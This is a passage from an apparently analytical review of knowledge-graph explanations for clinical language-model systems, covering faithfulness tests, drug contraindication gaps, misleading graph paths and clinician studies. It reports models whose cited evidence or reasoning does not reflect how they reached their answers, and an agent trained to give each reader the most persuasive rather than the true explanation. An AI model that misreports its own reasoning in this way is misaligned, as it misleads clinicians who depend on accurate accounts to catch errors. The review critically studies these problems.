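Canedo ran several of these comparisons on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 125 general-knowledge questions, none of them clinical. Most prompts contained 50 triples from Wikidata, an open general-purpose knowledge graph. Canedo built each set of triples around a known answer path, without using search software. The scores below are F1, the same kind of F-score as before, on a scale from 0 to 1.

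| Facts in the prompt | Told to use only the facts | Allowed to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer path with related facts | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Answer path with unrelated facts | 0.583 | not run |
| Another question's facts | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 (with a differently worded prompt) |

Replacing everything around the answer path with irrelevant triples did no measurable harm, and changed the score by only 0.003 in a comparison that used four of the six models. The path made up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so this shows that models can cope with a prompt that is about half irrelevant. The comparison didn't test a path among thousands of other facts.

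When the prompt contained another question's facts, the score fell from 0.627 to 0.231, even when the models could use their own knowledge. This swap replaced the whole graph, including the answer path. Since changing the facts around the path had no effect, the loss of the path is the most likely cause of the drop.

The remaining 0.231 came almost entirely from memory. When given the wrong facts, a model scored 0.551 on questions it could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on questions it couldn't. These correct answers correspond to group C in the invented table, where the answers are right but have nothing to do with the accompanying graph.

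The prompt's instructions affect test results as much as the graph does. With no facts in the prompt, the models scored 0.299 when allowed to answer from memory and 0.035 when told to use only the facts provided. A path can therefore seem necessary under one prompt but not under another. A hospital needs to test with the exact prompt its clinicians' system uses, because a supplier's results under a stricter prompt may not apply.

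Canedo also reports a misleadingly named "faithfulness" score, which was 0.914 when the prompt included related facts around the path. The score is the share of a model's cited triples that match triples in its prompt, so it detects invented evidence but not whether the model used the evidence it cited. A model could answer from memory, copy out a matching triple, and get a perfect score. When Canedo told the models to list their evidence before answering, the score rose by 0.028 but answer accuracy fell by 0.021.

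Experiments on citations suggest that the difference matters in practice. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguished a correct citation, which supports the statement, from a faithful one, which the model relied on. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a smaller model and better controls, and got lower figures. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, though the Ledger article was still in the prompt. This kind of edit moved 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a fourth set based on web pages.

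### Facts the model already knows

Medical facts are a hard case for these tests because language models are trained on so much medical text. In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested four models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with and without facts from the PrimeKG knowledge graph. One method supplied facts that were near the question's concepts in the graph. The other used an agent that wrote database queries, corrected them if they failed, and passed on the results. They then repeated the agent test on a graph of invented drugs and diseases, which no model could have learned about in training.

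| Model | MedQA, no graph | MedQA, nearby facts | MedQA, agent | Invented facts, no graph | Invented facts, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 23.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% | 22.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 23.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 21.3% | 100% |

PrimeKG changed MedQA scores by at most 3.4 points, and the largest change was a decrease. With 150 to 200 questions per test, differences this small could easily be due to chance. On questions about the invented facts, the same agent raised every model's accuracy from chance (25%, with four options) to nearly perfect.

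Both researchers have addresses at samyama.ai, which develops samyama-graph, the graph database used in the experiments. They therefore have an interest in concluding that graphs help with private data, since a hospital would buy such a database for that purpose. They put the MedQA result first, although it goes against that interest. They also released their code, so others can check both findings.

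Their explanation is that the facts in a public graph are redundant because the models have already learned them. That is plausible, but it's also possible that on MedQA the agent's queries often didn't return the facts needed to answer the questions, even though they returned something 82% of the time. An exam question may depend on the order of tests or the interpretation of an image, which PrimeKG's edges don't cover. The invented questions, by contrast, were all answerable from the graph.

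A third experiment, by Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, addresses this objection. They put 24 textbook facts and 80 invented ones into one graph and asked questions that the graph could answer. On the textbook facts, every model scored 100% with or without the graph. On the invented ones, the models scored between 22% and 33% without the graph and 100% with it. A simple lookup program with no language model scored 100% on both. This is good evidence that the graph is redundant for facts the models already know, although a model that already scores 100% has no room to improve.

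A model can also get a fact right when that fact wasn't in its training data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru gave the models the condition treated by each of 13 drugs that the FDA approved in 2026, and asked them to pick the drug from a list of recent ones. The models picked the right drug about 84% of the time without a graph, apparently because drug names contain clues. For instance, a name ending in "-penem" suggests an antibiotic. A hospital that tests its system on newly approved drugs to rule out prior knowledge may therefore still be testing the model's knowledge of naming conventions.

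*MedRAG* (2025) found that a small version of Llama 3.1 diagnosed more accurately when given the correct graph knowledge than when given random graph knowledge or none. The average gain was 19% to 27%, depending on how specific the diagnosis had to be. A small model on a specialised task probably has more to gain from a graph than GPT-5.2 does on exam questions.

If the model already learned in training that metformin treats type 2 diabetes, removing that edge from the graph doesn't change the recommendation, and the hospital can't tell from this whether the model used the edge. The path on the screen may still help a clinician check the advice, but the recommendation didn't depend on it. For a rule that exists only in the hospital's own graph, a path that looks the same might be the only basis for the advice.

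The distinction matters when the graph and the model's memory disagree, and experiments show that a model can follow either one. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment's name in real clinical trial reports with a nonsense word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a poison. Nine language models mostly accepted the altered evidence and answered with confidence, even when the "treatment" was heroin. Without the trial reports, the same models were more likely to say they were uncertain. The test changed the question as well as the evidence, so the models weren't contradicting an answer they had just given.

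*HealthContradict* (2025) tested that more directly. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) changed 58.7% of its initially correct answers after seeing misleading text, and kept 66.5% of its initially wrong answers after seeing correct text. Medical training reduced both kinds of error. Meditron3, a biomedical version of the same model, changed 31.9% of its correct answers and still kept 38.3% of its wrong ones.

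A hospital can test its own system by replacing a fact in the graph with a false one. Suppose the graph stores 30 as the minimum eGFR for metformin, and the system recommends metformin for a patient with an eGFR of 55. The tester changes the minimum to 60 and runs the same case again. If the system still recommends metformin, a real change to the minimum might not affect its recommendations either.

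### Clinical findings that the answer did not need

The same method can test whether a model's answer depends on the patient findings it gives as reasons. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 MedQA questions and asked each for an answer and the key clinical concepts behind it. They then deleted one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. A knowledge-graph path that starts from a patient's symptoms also implies that those symptoms were reasons for the answer, though the study didn't involve a knowledge graph.

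Deleting a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. The rate was lowest for symptoms (19.2%) and highest for anatomical findings (31.8%). It was also lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts, then justify them in respectable-sounding clinical language.

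That may be so, but redundant clues would produce the same pattern. Exam writers often include several clues to one diagnosis, and a model that uses all of them will usually keep its answer when one is removed, especially on an easy question. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues and the model's memory can distort their score, and recommend deleting several concepts together in future work.

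Random variation is a more serious problem, because the paper doesn't report rerunning the unedited question after each deletion for comparison. It does report a separate consistency test, with each question asked ten times, and those results allow a rough check.

| Model | Plain reruns that departed from the usual answer | Deletions that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 4% | 23% |
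| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax | 9% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 28% |

If random variation changed answers as often after a deletion as it did in the plain reruns, the deletions probably caused most of MedGemma's changes, while nearly all of OpenBioLLM's could be noise. The true share of concepts that mattered would then be well below 23.3%. Noise could also explain part of the paradox, because a model that is unsure of a question is more likely both to get it wrong and to change its answer at random. Its incorrect answers will therefore seem to depend more on the concepts it cites.

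It is also unclear what there was to delete in the paper's worked example, which concerns a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. One of the concepts that supposedly drove the answer is "DiGeorge syndrome", but that is the diagnosis the model inferred, and the term doesn't appear in the paper's summary of the case. A graph path can contain the same kind of intermediate conclusion, and to remove one, a tester has to remove the findings or edges that lead to it.

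## What an accurate path can leave out

A recommendation can depend entirely on its path and still be wrong for the patient. In the metformin example, a system that follows the "treats" edge displays a true path that produced its recommendation. But the path omits the FDA's contraindication below an eGFR of 30, and this patient's eGFR is 28.

### The rule and the patient's value

To reach the right answer for this patient, the system also needs the patient's eGFR and a qualified triple, which is a triple with a condition attached: "metformin, contraindicated in, kidney impairment, *if eGFR is below 30*".

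| Added to the "treats" path | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | metformin | the path is all the system has |
| the eGFR of 28 | metformin | no fact connects the number to the drug |
| the qualified triple | metformin | nothing shows that this patient is below 30 |
| both | no metformin | 28 is below 30 |

*Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) runs the same four-way comparison on real hospital records. One patient was an 83-year-old woman in intensive care who was receiving the antibiotic vancomycin. Her blood tests pointed to severe kidney impairment, but her record had no coded diagnoses. The researchers asked a language model whether vancomycin was contraindicated for her. The expected answer was yes, because PrimeKG lists kidney disease among the drug's contraindications. The model gave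 "yes" a probability of 0.011 with neither the blood tests nor PrimeKG's list, 0.026 with only the blood tests, 0.002 with only the list, and 0.651 with both.

On 3,200 questions that needed both sources, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "yes" cases and "no" cases) was 53% or lower with one source or none, and 65% with both. Guessing would give 50%. The model still got about a third of the questions wrong when the prompt contained everything it needed.

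The situation is common. In 29.9% of 28,582 intensive-care stays, a laboratory result showed an organ problem that was missing from the coded diagnoses, while the patient was receiving a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for that problem. A path that starts from diagnosis codes would miss the problem in all of these stays. PrimeKG's "contraindicated" edges cover much more than outright bans, so the figure isn't a rate of dangerous prescribing.

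### Dose, severity and timing

Doctors do give vancomycin to patients with kidney disease, for example, but they reduce or space out the doses and monitor the level in the blood. An edge that reads "vancomycin, contraindicated in, kidney disease" leaves out the option of giving the drug with these precautions.

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, looked up 1,416 of PrimeKG's contraindications in the FDA labels of the drugs concerned. Only 2.6% of the conditions appeared in the labels' "Contraindications" sections, and 22.9% appeared anywhere in the labels. Part of the shortfall comes from wording, since PrimeKG may record "adult-onset myasthenia gravis" where a text has only "myasthenia gravis". But when four people read a sample of the sentences that matched a contraindication, they classed more than 80% as warnings or precautions and only 10% to 11% as formal prohibitions. A clinician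 who sees "contraindicated" on a graph edge can't tell which of these it represents.

Even the metformin rule needs more than one threshold. The FDA's advice depends on the patient's eGFR, whether they already take the drug, and any upcoming procedure.

| eGFR | Situation | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| below 30 | any | do not use; stop if already taking it |
| 30 to 45 | not yet taking metformin | starting is not recommended |
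| falls below 45 | already taking metformin | weigh the benefits and risks of continuing |
| 30 to 60 | about to have a scan with iodinated contrast dye | stop at or before the scan and recheck the eGFR 48 hours later |

Two patients with an eGFR of 40 can get different advice because only one of them already takes metformin. A qualified triple could hold these conditions if it had fields for the eGFR range, the current treatment and any planned procedure. The patient's eGFR value also needs a date. The FDA calls for an eGFR test at least once a year for everyone on metformin, so a reassuring result from three years ago shouldn't satisfy the rule.

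### Evidence against the recommendation

PrimeKG has 30,675 contraindication edges and 9,388 indication edges, or about three contraindications for every indication. A search that follows only indication edges from a disease to a drug misses all the contraindications. The simplest remedy is to look up the drug's contraindications separately and display the path together with any that match the patient.

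This lookup has to return the whole list. Du and colleagues tested the effect of incomplete lists, using yes-or-no questions about whether an item was on one of a drug's lists. With at most 12 edges in the prompt, the model answered yes for only 48% of the items that were on the list, apparently because it treated a missing edge as a sign that the relation didn't exist. With complete lists, it answered yes for 91%. For side effects, balanced accuracy was lower with the shortened list (64%) than with no list (73%). PrimeKG records a median of 43 side effects per drug, so a 12-edge list omitted the one in question 78% of the time. Warning the model that the list might be incomplete helped with one type of question and made no difference to the others.

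The same study suggests that the language model could not supply a missing contraindication from memory. Without any graph facts, it scored 93% on questions about what drugs treat but only 54% on questions about contraindications. Complete lists raised these scores to 99% and 96%. Rayeed and colleagues offer a likely reason. For the same 574 drugs, Wikipedia and PubMed abstracts together named 29% of the indications but only 16% of the contraindications, whereas FDA labels named both at about the same rate. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, since nobody outside the companies knows exactly what most models were trained on. Both studies also use PrimeKG as the answer key, so a model loses marks for disagreeing with PrimeKG's more doubtful contraindications.

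Rayeed and colleagues then tried sending safety questions to the FDA label instead of general text. On the 135 questions where the label named the condition, the accuracy of three small language models rose from 40.0% to 55.8%. On the other 211, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. The gain over all 346 questions was about 3 points, much smaller than the 15.8 points in the paper's abstract. A system that used this method would need to check first whether the label covers the patient's condition, and tell the clinician when it doesn't.

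### Rejected alternatives

Metformin and insulin both treat type 2 diabetes, so the displayed path would still be true if one drug replaced the other, and it gives no reason to choose between them. A contrastive explanation would give the reason, which is that metformin, unlike insulin, has an eGFR limit that rules it out for this patient.

To produce such an explanation, the system has to look up the same kinds of facts for every candidate. Du and colleagues tested whether a language model could use facts presented this way. They gave it five drugs that a patient was receiving and asked which one PrimeKG linked to the patient's condition through a particular relation, such as a contraindication. The model ranked the right drug first 57.5% of the time when it had both the patient's results and the graph facts for all five drugs, and about 30% of the time or less when either was missing. Guessing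 would give 20%.

Another method in the same test, adapted from a system called GraphCare, scored slightly higher, at 60.9%. But its score rose to 64.5% when the researchers removed the patient's data, so it was mostly ranking drugs by their general properties. On the 598 cases where those properties pointed to the wrong drug, it scored 37.5%, compared with 58.2% for the method of Du and colleagues. A contrastive explanation from such a system could look personal even though the comparison behind it hardly depended on the patient. The experiment measured a model's choices, so it doesn't show whether clinicians would choose better if they saw the comparison.

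### Strength of evidence and patient preferences

An edge based on several large trials looks the same as one based on a single case report. Guidelines often state how strong the evidence is. The American Diabetes Association, for instance, grades the evidence for each of its recommendations. Seneviratne and colleagues have a provenance model that can store such grades. They also modelled the study participants, so that a doctor could look for research on people with the same combination of diseases as their own patient, or from the same ethnic group.

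Some developers use a language model to check the evidence. *An evidence-weighted knowledge framework with path-aware reasoning for personalized lifestyle management* describes a verifier based on GPT-5.2 that checks whether each extracted triple is complete, fits the graph's format and is supported by the evidence, then corrects errors. This can remove unsupported edges, but a clinician would still need to see how strongly the evidence supports the remaining ones.

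An explanation can omit context even when the graph contains it. *Explainable AI for Estimating Pathogenicity of Genetic Variants Using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (Abe, Tago and colleagues, 2023) argues that highlighting only the nodes that contributed most to a prediction leaves physicians without the facts they need to interpret it. A node labelled "pathogenic" means little without the name of the genetic variant and the database that classified it. The paper's system uses rules to add these facts and writes the result as sentences. It ranks the sentences by multiplying each node's contribution to the prediction by its preset importance to physicians. This is sensible for readability, but the order no longer shows which nodes contributed most to the prediction.

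Patient preferences are harder to include because they aren't general medical facts. A graph can store the fact that metformin commonly causes diarrhoea and nausea, but it can't store in advance that one patient would accept a few weeks of nausea to avoid injections and another has already stopped taking the drug because of it. RES-MR, the drug recommender that sets a personal safety limit from past prescriptions, infers something similar, but past prescriptions reflect the doctors' choices as well as the patient's. A system could instead record what the patient said, with the date, and display "not asked" if nobody has asked.

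### Direction and sign

Many graphs have vague relations such as "associated with" or "affects", and a path of such edges can point to a drug that makes the disease worse. Metformin lowers the liver's production of glucose. Prednisone, a steroid, raises it. If both edges are stored as "affects", the two drugs have identical paths to type 2 diabetes:

drug → affects → liver glucose production → affects → blood glucose → associated with → type 2 diabetes

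In *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a review of AI for finding new uses for old drugs, Hazra and Anandaram (2026) point out that closeness in a network doesn't establish that a drug will treat a disease. The drug also has to push its target in the right direction for that disease, at a dose patients can reach. They count TxGNN among the methods whose suggestions still need this kind of pharmacological and clinical testing.

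One remedy is to put a sign on every edge. *Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build a graph in which each edge is +1 if the first item increases the second and −1 if the first decreases the second. Multiplying the signs along a path gives the overall effect. For metformin, −1 × +1 = −1, so blood glucose falls. For prednisone, +1 × +1 = +1, so blood glucose rises.

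Different paths can also disagree, so the method weights each one by how well it survives a series of checks and adds up the weights on each side:

confidence = |weight for "more" − weight for "less"| ÷ (total weight) × log(1 + number of paths)

Suppose two paths with a combined weight of 0.9 predict a rise and one path with a weight of 0.5 predicts a fall. With natural logarithms, the confidence is 0.4 ÷ 1.4 × log 4 = 0.40. If the confidence is too low and a language model given the paths reaches a different answer from theirs, the system uses the language model's answer.

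Showing both sides is better than showing one path, but the formula gives a single unopposed path that passed the checks a confidence of log 2 = 0.69, however small its weight. Weak evidence with no opposition can therefore score higher than strong evidence with some. If the graph is missing facts, a path may be unopposed only because nobody entered the opposing fact.

Lan and colleagues report higher accuracy than other language-model methods on three sets of questions, one of them medical. Every question was about whether an outcome would become more or less likely, so the tests don't show whether the method can recognise that a treatment has no effect.

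### From the patient's notes to graph concepts

Every fact in a path can be true even when the path starts from a concept that misrepresents the patient's notes. DR.KNOWS turned a note of no known drug allergies into the concept "drug allergy", so even true facts about drug allergies would have been misleading.

Structured records have the same problem. Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases, and Du and colleagues found 21 codes whose meaning differs between the ninth and tenth editions. For example, E8341 means a transport accident in one edition and too much magnesium in the blood in the other. A program that looks up the code without the edition can mistake a transport accident for a metabolic disorder.

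They also lost information when matching hospital records to standard concepts. They matched 80.5% of the diagnosis entries for diseases. Of the 10,237 codes they matched, 22% matched only through a broader parent concept, which can remove important detail. If "stage 4 chronic kidney disease" becomes "kidney disease", the graph no longer shows that the patient is below the kidney-function limit for metformin. For drugs, they matched 91.1% of prescriptions by volume (after removing items such as diluents) but only 47.9% of the distinct drug entries. Common drugs matched better than unusual ones, so patients taking unusual drugs were more likely to have gaps in the graph.

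Images also have to be converted. Du and colleagues used a vision model to turn chest X-rays into named findings, but at its default threshold the model reported some findings up to 21.8 times as often as they occurred. They fixed this by using reference labels to set a separate threshold for each finding.

High coverage doesn't guarantee that the concepts connect to anything useful. In a second graph, about Alzheimer's disease, a better matching table raised the share of brain-scan measurements linked to a concept from 35.8% to 88.4%, but all 80 concepts still had no path to any disease, drug or symptom. The researchers added a second set of links that connected most of the scan findings, but nobody had yet reviewed the 96 proposed matches those links relied on.

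The best safeguard in their design is that it stores each patient observation, with its source and time, separately from the graph concept and links the two with a single edge. A clinician can then see that "drug allergy" came from a sentence that ruled it out. Das and colleagues record "not measured" separately from "does not match", which guards against the related error of mistaking a missing value for a normal result.

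### Errors and gaps in the graph

Published checks of medical graphs usually find that nearly all the facts are right. *MEDAKA* (2025) used language models to extract facts from drug leaflets, and human annotators judged 96.6% of 3,549 triples correct, 2.5% partly correct and 0.9% wrong. In *Construction of a Linked Data Set of COVID-19 Knowledge Graphs*, three postgraduate students who specialised in knowledge graphs judged 98.35% of a sample of facts correct. In *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (2026), two clinicians gave 50 edges inferred by a language model an average rating of 4.84 out of 5.

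These figures measure whether the stored facts are true, so a graph could score 100% while omitting every contraindication. Testing for gaps requires a list of what the graph should contain. *Computer-Interpretable Domain Knowledge for Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* describes such a test. Experts supplied the answers to 24 clinical and research questions, and the developers counted how many of those answers their graph returned. The graph answered 5 questions fully, 18 partly and 1 not at all. A clinician who got one of the 18 partial answers would see only true statements, with no sign that others were missing.

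The facts in a knowledge graph can also be wrong. Du and colleagues compared PrimeKG, a widely used graph, with prescribing in 183,950 hospital admissions. Patients with a disease had on average about three times the odds of receiving a drug that PrimeKG lists as a treatment for it, but they were no less likely to receive the drugs it lists as contraindicated. Prescribing consistently supported 649 of the contraindications and consistently went against 1,817.

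At least one of the 1,817 is a clear error. PrimeKG lists the blood thinner fondaparinux as contraindicated in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous fall in platelets caused by another blood thinner, heparin, although fondaparinux is a standard treatment for it. Others may be cautions that PrimeKG stores as contraindications, or rules that doctors break. For example, before the FDA relaxed the metformin rule in 2016, studies had found doctors prescribing the drug outside its label to patients with mild or moderate kidney disease. Prescribing records therefore can't settle which edges are wrong, but they are an easy way to choose which ones a clinician should review first.

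The language model did not filter out these errors. When given PrimeKG's facts, it shifted its answers towards PrimeKG about as much for the contradicted edges as for the supported ones. Du and colleagues conclude that tracing an answer to an edge doesn't establish that the answer is clinically correct.

Most of the diseases that TxGNN covers have no approved drug, so the only available path for one of them may run through a better-studied disease. An honest display would show that the graph contains no treatment for the disease itself.

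Source texts also go out of date. Rayeed and colleagues cite a 2014 audit in which more than a third of Wikipedia's drug articles had not been updated within a year of an FDA safety warning. A graph that draws on such text has the same delay, and adding today's date to the edge would hide it. The useful date is that of the regulator's or guideline's latest revision.

### Shortcuts, parallel paths and hubs

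Even a complete and accurate graph can yield a poor path, because some nodes connect to almost everything. "Nausea", for example, links metformin to many antibiotics. REx discourages such paths by rewarding specific nodes, and Lan and colleagues penalise both generic nodes and long paths. Penalising length makes paths easier to read but favours those that skip steps.

Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, measured how often the shortest path differs from the intended reasoning. They used GPT-4.1 to write questions from small pieces of Wikidata and list the triples needed to answer each one, then checked the answers with a formal query. This produced 32,099 questions with a known line of reasoning.

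One example question is whether the grandchild of Gregory the Illuminator is a saint. The intended path goes from Gregory to his child, then to the grandchild, then to "saint". But Gregory was also a saint, so the graph has a one-hop path from him to "saint". That path is true and ends at the right answer, but it is about the wrong person. Cattaneo and colleagues call this a shortcut. A second problem is parallel paths, where several routes of the same length reach the answer and at most one follows the intended reasoning.

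The metformin graph can have both problems. If it stores the kidney impairment as a diagnosis, two parallel two-hop paths lead from the patient to metformin, one through "treats" and the other through "contraindicated in", and they support opposite decisions. If it stores only the eGFR, the contraindication path becomes patient → eGFR 28 → severe kidney impairment → metformin. That path has three hops, so a shortest-path search returns only the "treats" path.

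| Hops in the intended reasoning | Intended triples that lie on a shortest path | Shortest-path triples that belong to the intended reasoning | Average number of triples on shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 90% | 53% | 19.6 |
| 3 | 55% | 30% | 46.3 |
| 4 | 28% | 13% | 100.4 |

At four hops, only about one in eight triples on the shortest paths is part of the intended reasoning. Some shortcuts are harmless, such as linking a Dutch village directly to the Netherlands instead of through its municipality. But GPT-4o-mini, which could answer every test question from the intended triples, did much worse on the longer questions when given the shortest paths instead.

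These percentages come from a general-knowledge graph. Cattaneo and colleagues also generated about a thousand questions from Hetionet, a biomedical graph, but only to show that their method works there, so the overlap in medicine could be higher or lower. The finding still matters for tools such as VeriLLMed, which use shortest routes as reference paths, because a model that reasoned correctly through a longer route could look wrong.

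Training on the intended paths helps somewhat. Three search methods trained this way led to 4% to 14% more correct answers than the same methods trained on shortest paths. With one of them, the share of retrieved triples that belonged to the intended reasoning rose from 10% to 24%. For drug recommendations, a designer could more simply require a separate search for contraindications, using the patient's current values, before the system displays any path. That search would find the three-hop route to the kidney warning even if many shorter routes lead to metformin.

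## What clinicians make of graph paths

Researchers have rarely observed people reading a graph path and deciding what to do with it. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reviewed 274 papers on healthcare applications and found that 84 had no evaluation with users. The few studies of graph paths are small. Some measure which explanation people prefer or find useful, and others measure how confident people feel and how long they take. Very few measure whether people reach the right answer, which matters most to patients.

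### Why DrugExplorer displays paths

TxGNN's screen displays paths largely because of an earlier design project by several of the same researchers. *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes DrugExplorer, a tool for biologists, physicians and pharmacologists who have a list of drugs from a graph neural network and can test only a few of them.

The designers could have presented the explainer's output in several ways. A node display lists the important neighbours of the drug and of the disease, a subgraph display draws a web of connected facts around both, and a path display picks out chains of facts that run from one to the other. The team chose paths because they have the same structure as the explanation an expert would give a colleague. For example, an expert might say that ibuprofen treats pain because it inhibits COX, an enzyme the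 body needs to make prostaglandins, which help cause pain.

Wang and colleagues deliberately separated this choice of format from the algorithm behind it. TxGNN doesn't follow a path when it scores a drug, so a display that resembles an expert's reasoning can mislead the expert about how the model scores drugs.

DrugExplorer could make this worse by letting users hide any type of path they find unconvincing. The paper's example is a path that links a drug to a disease because the proteins involved are both *absent* from the same part of the body. An expert would be right to find that link weak. But if the model relied on such links, they are a good reason to distrust its prediction, and a user who hides them sees only the more convincing paths.

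### Which explanations experts prefer

The most one-sided preference result comes from *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction* (2025). Wang, Vinh and colleagues (not the Wang behind DrugExplorer) trained a small language model to predict whether a patient would have a given disease, such as pneumonia, at their next hospital visit. GPT-4o wrote the rationales used for training. The researchers gave it paths from PrimeKG and the correct answer, and told it to mention neither and to reason as if it had found the paths itself.

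Two raters, a professor of medicine and a student on a combined medical and research degree, then compared the model's outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Over 115 cases, they preferred the trained model's graph-guided rationale 96.5% of the time for clarity, 94.8% for choice of evidence and 98.3% for medical correctness.

The graph doesn't fully explain this preference, because the comparison model had no training for the task. It predicted correctly only 47% of the time, compared with about 85% for the trained model, so the trained model was right where the other was wrong in at least 38% of cases. The raters could see this because they were shown the true outcome, and their definition of correctness included consistency with it. Much of the remaining preference may be for GPT-4o's writing style, which the trained model had learned to imitate.

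A fairer comparison would have included the version that the researchers trained on rationales written without the graph. That version predicted about as well as the graph version, with an accuracy of 86.1% compared with 85.4%. The graph version was better at ranking patients by risk, with an AUROC of 0.70 compared with 0.66. (AUROC is the chance that a patient who gets the disease receives a higher score than one who doesn't.) The raters weren't shown the version without the graph, so how much the graph contributed to their preference is unknown. Both raters judged 55 of the cases, but the paper prints only symbols where the figures for their agreement should be.

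Nunes, Guerreiro and Pesquita (2026) made a better-matched comparison in *Agentic Personas for Adaptive Scientific Explanations with Knowledge Graphs*. They started from REx, the agent that learns to follow a path through a graph from a drug to a disease, and asked whether different experts want different paths.

Eleven biomedical experts first commented on paths from four systems, and a clustering program sorted their responses into two groups. A language model turned each group into a fictional expert. "Elena" wants detailed biological mechanisms and dislikes vague relations such as "causes". "Leo" wants a short explanation with one clear connection. Elena is based on 13 responses and Leo on only two. GPT-4o-mini then played each character and scored the agent's paths during training, so that one version of REx was trained to match Elena's preferences and another to match Leo's.

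A second group of 22 people with biomedical backgrounds, mostly early-career researchers, answered three questions that matched each of them to Elena or Leo. They then compared the ordinary REx explanation with the one adapted to their character for each of ten proposed drug treatments. Elena's group chose the adapted version in 76 of 100 comparisons, and Leo's group chose it in 76 of 120.

These are clear majorities, although the significance test seems to treat 120 choices by 12 people as if 120 people had made them. The bigger problem is that nobody saw the explanation adapted to the other character, so Elena's group might have liked Leo's version just as much. People in Leo's group complained that the ordinary explanations were "too complex", and one person praised an Elena explanation for being simpler, so perhaps most readers just want a tidier path. The text beside each graph also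 differed, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the adapted version to suit the character's priorities.

Tidier explanations can seem less complete. For one of the ten treatments, participants rated the ordinary explanation 4.09 out of 5 for completeness, Leo's version 3.00 and Elena's 3.20. Participants rated explanations and chose between them but didn't have to decide whether a treatment would work, and the paper doesn't describe any of the ten as a wrong suggestion.

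Training an agent to give explanations that a simulated expert prefers teaches it to be plausible, although the adapted agent also predicted slightly better than ordinary REx. If a hospital used such an agent to check another system's suggestions, the agent would give each reader the argument that reader finds most convincing, regardless of what had actually produced the suggestion.

People's first preferences can also change quickly. During the tutorial for the DrugExplorer experiment, one participant called the subgraph display "so much better than others". After using all the displays to judge real predictions, the same person said the path display gave the same information more directly and the subgraph was just more attractive. Two other participants changed their minds too. Wang and colleagues conclude that experts may give inaccurate feedback on explanations they haven't yet used for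 a task, which is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask for opinions.

### Whether they find explanations useful

Huang and colleagues report that 11 of the 12 experts in the TxGNN pilot agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable. Eight said they would not rely on the predictions without explanations.

Ten cancer specialists at a Madrid hospital were much less impressed by a different graph-based system. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* (2023), Anjara, Janik and colleagues tested a prototype from the European project CLARIFY, which predicts whether lung cancer will return after treatment. Its model learned from a knowledge graph of patients, but the explanation showed two or three similar patients and no paths. The specialists looked at a risk score, then at the score with its explanation, and said what they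 were thinking as they did so.

| Response | Specialists, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The explanation confused or misled me | 7 |
| The system is overwhelming | 5 |
| The system is useful as it stands | 4 |
| I would recommend it to a colleague | 3 |

Six couldn't see the system fitting into their working day, although four of them would use it if the team changed it.

Several of their complaints would apply to graph paths too. Some specialists thought that the score came from the two or three patients on the screen, although the model had learned from more than a thousand. Someone who sees ten of BioPathNet's paths could likewise assume that those ten produced the whole score. One specialist said, "The table gives information about the patient that I already know", and wanted to know which factors raised the risk. A path that begins "patient has type 2 diabetes" would also repeat what the clinician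 already knows. Others wanted to change the treatment and see how the risk changed, which neither a list of similar patients nor a fixed path can show.

The specialists also wanted to know how accurate the model was, which wasn't shown on the screen. In a separate test, it was right for 68% of the patients. The specialists saw two real cases, but the study didn't test whether they could recognise a wrong prediction. It's also hard to know why they were so much less satisfied than the TxGNN experts, because the two groups had different kinds of explanation and different tasks. The specialists were thinking about treating a patient, while the TxGNN experts were assessing ideas for research.

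A study of auditors suggests one reason medical experts might like paths. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, gave 20 practising auditors the conclusions of a simulated expert system with three kinds of explanation. A trace listed the steps that led to the conclusion, a justification gave the reasons behind a step, and a strategy explanation described the overall approach to the problem. Justifications were the most effective at changing the auditors' attitudes towards the system.

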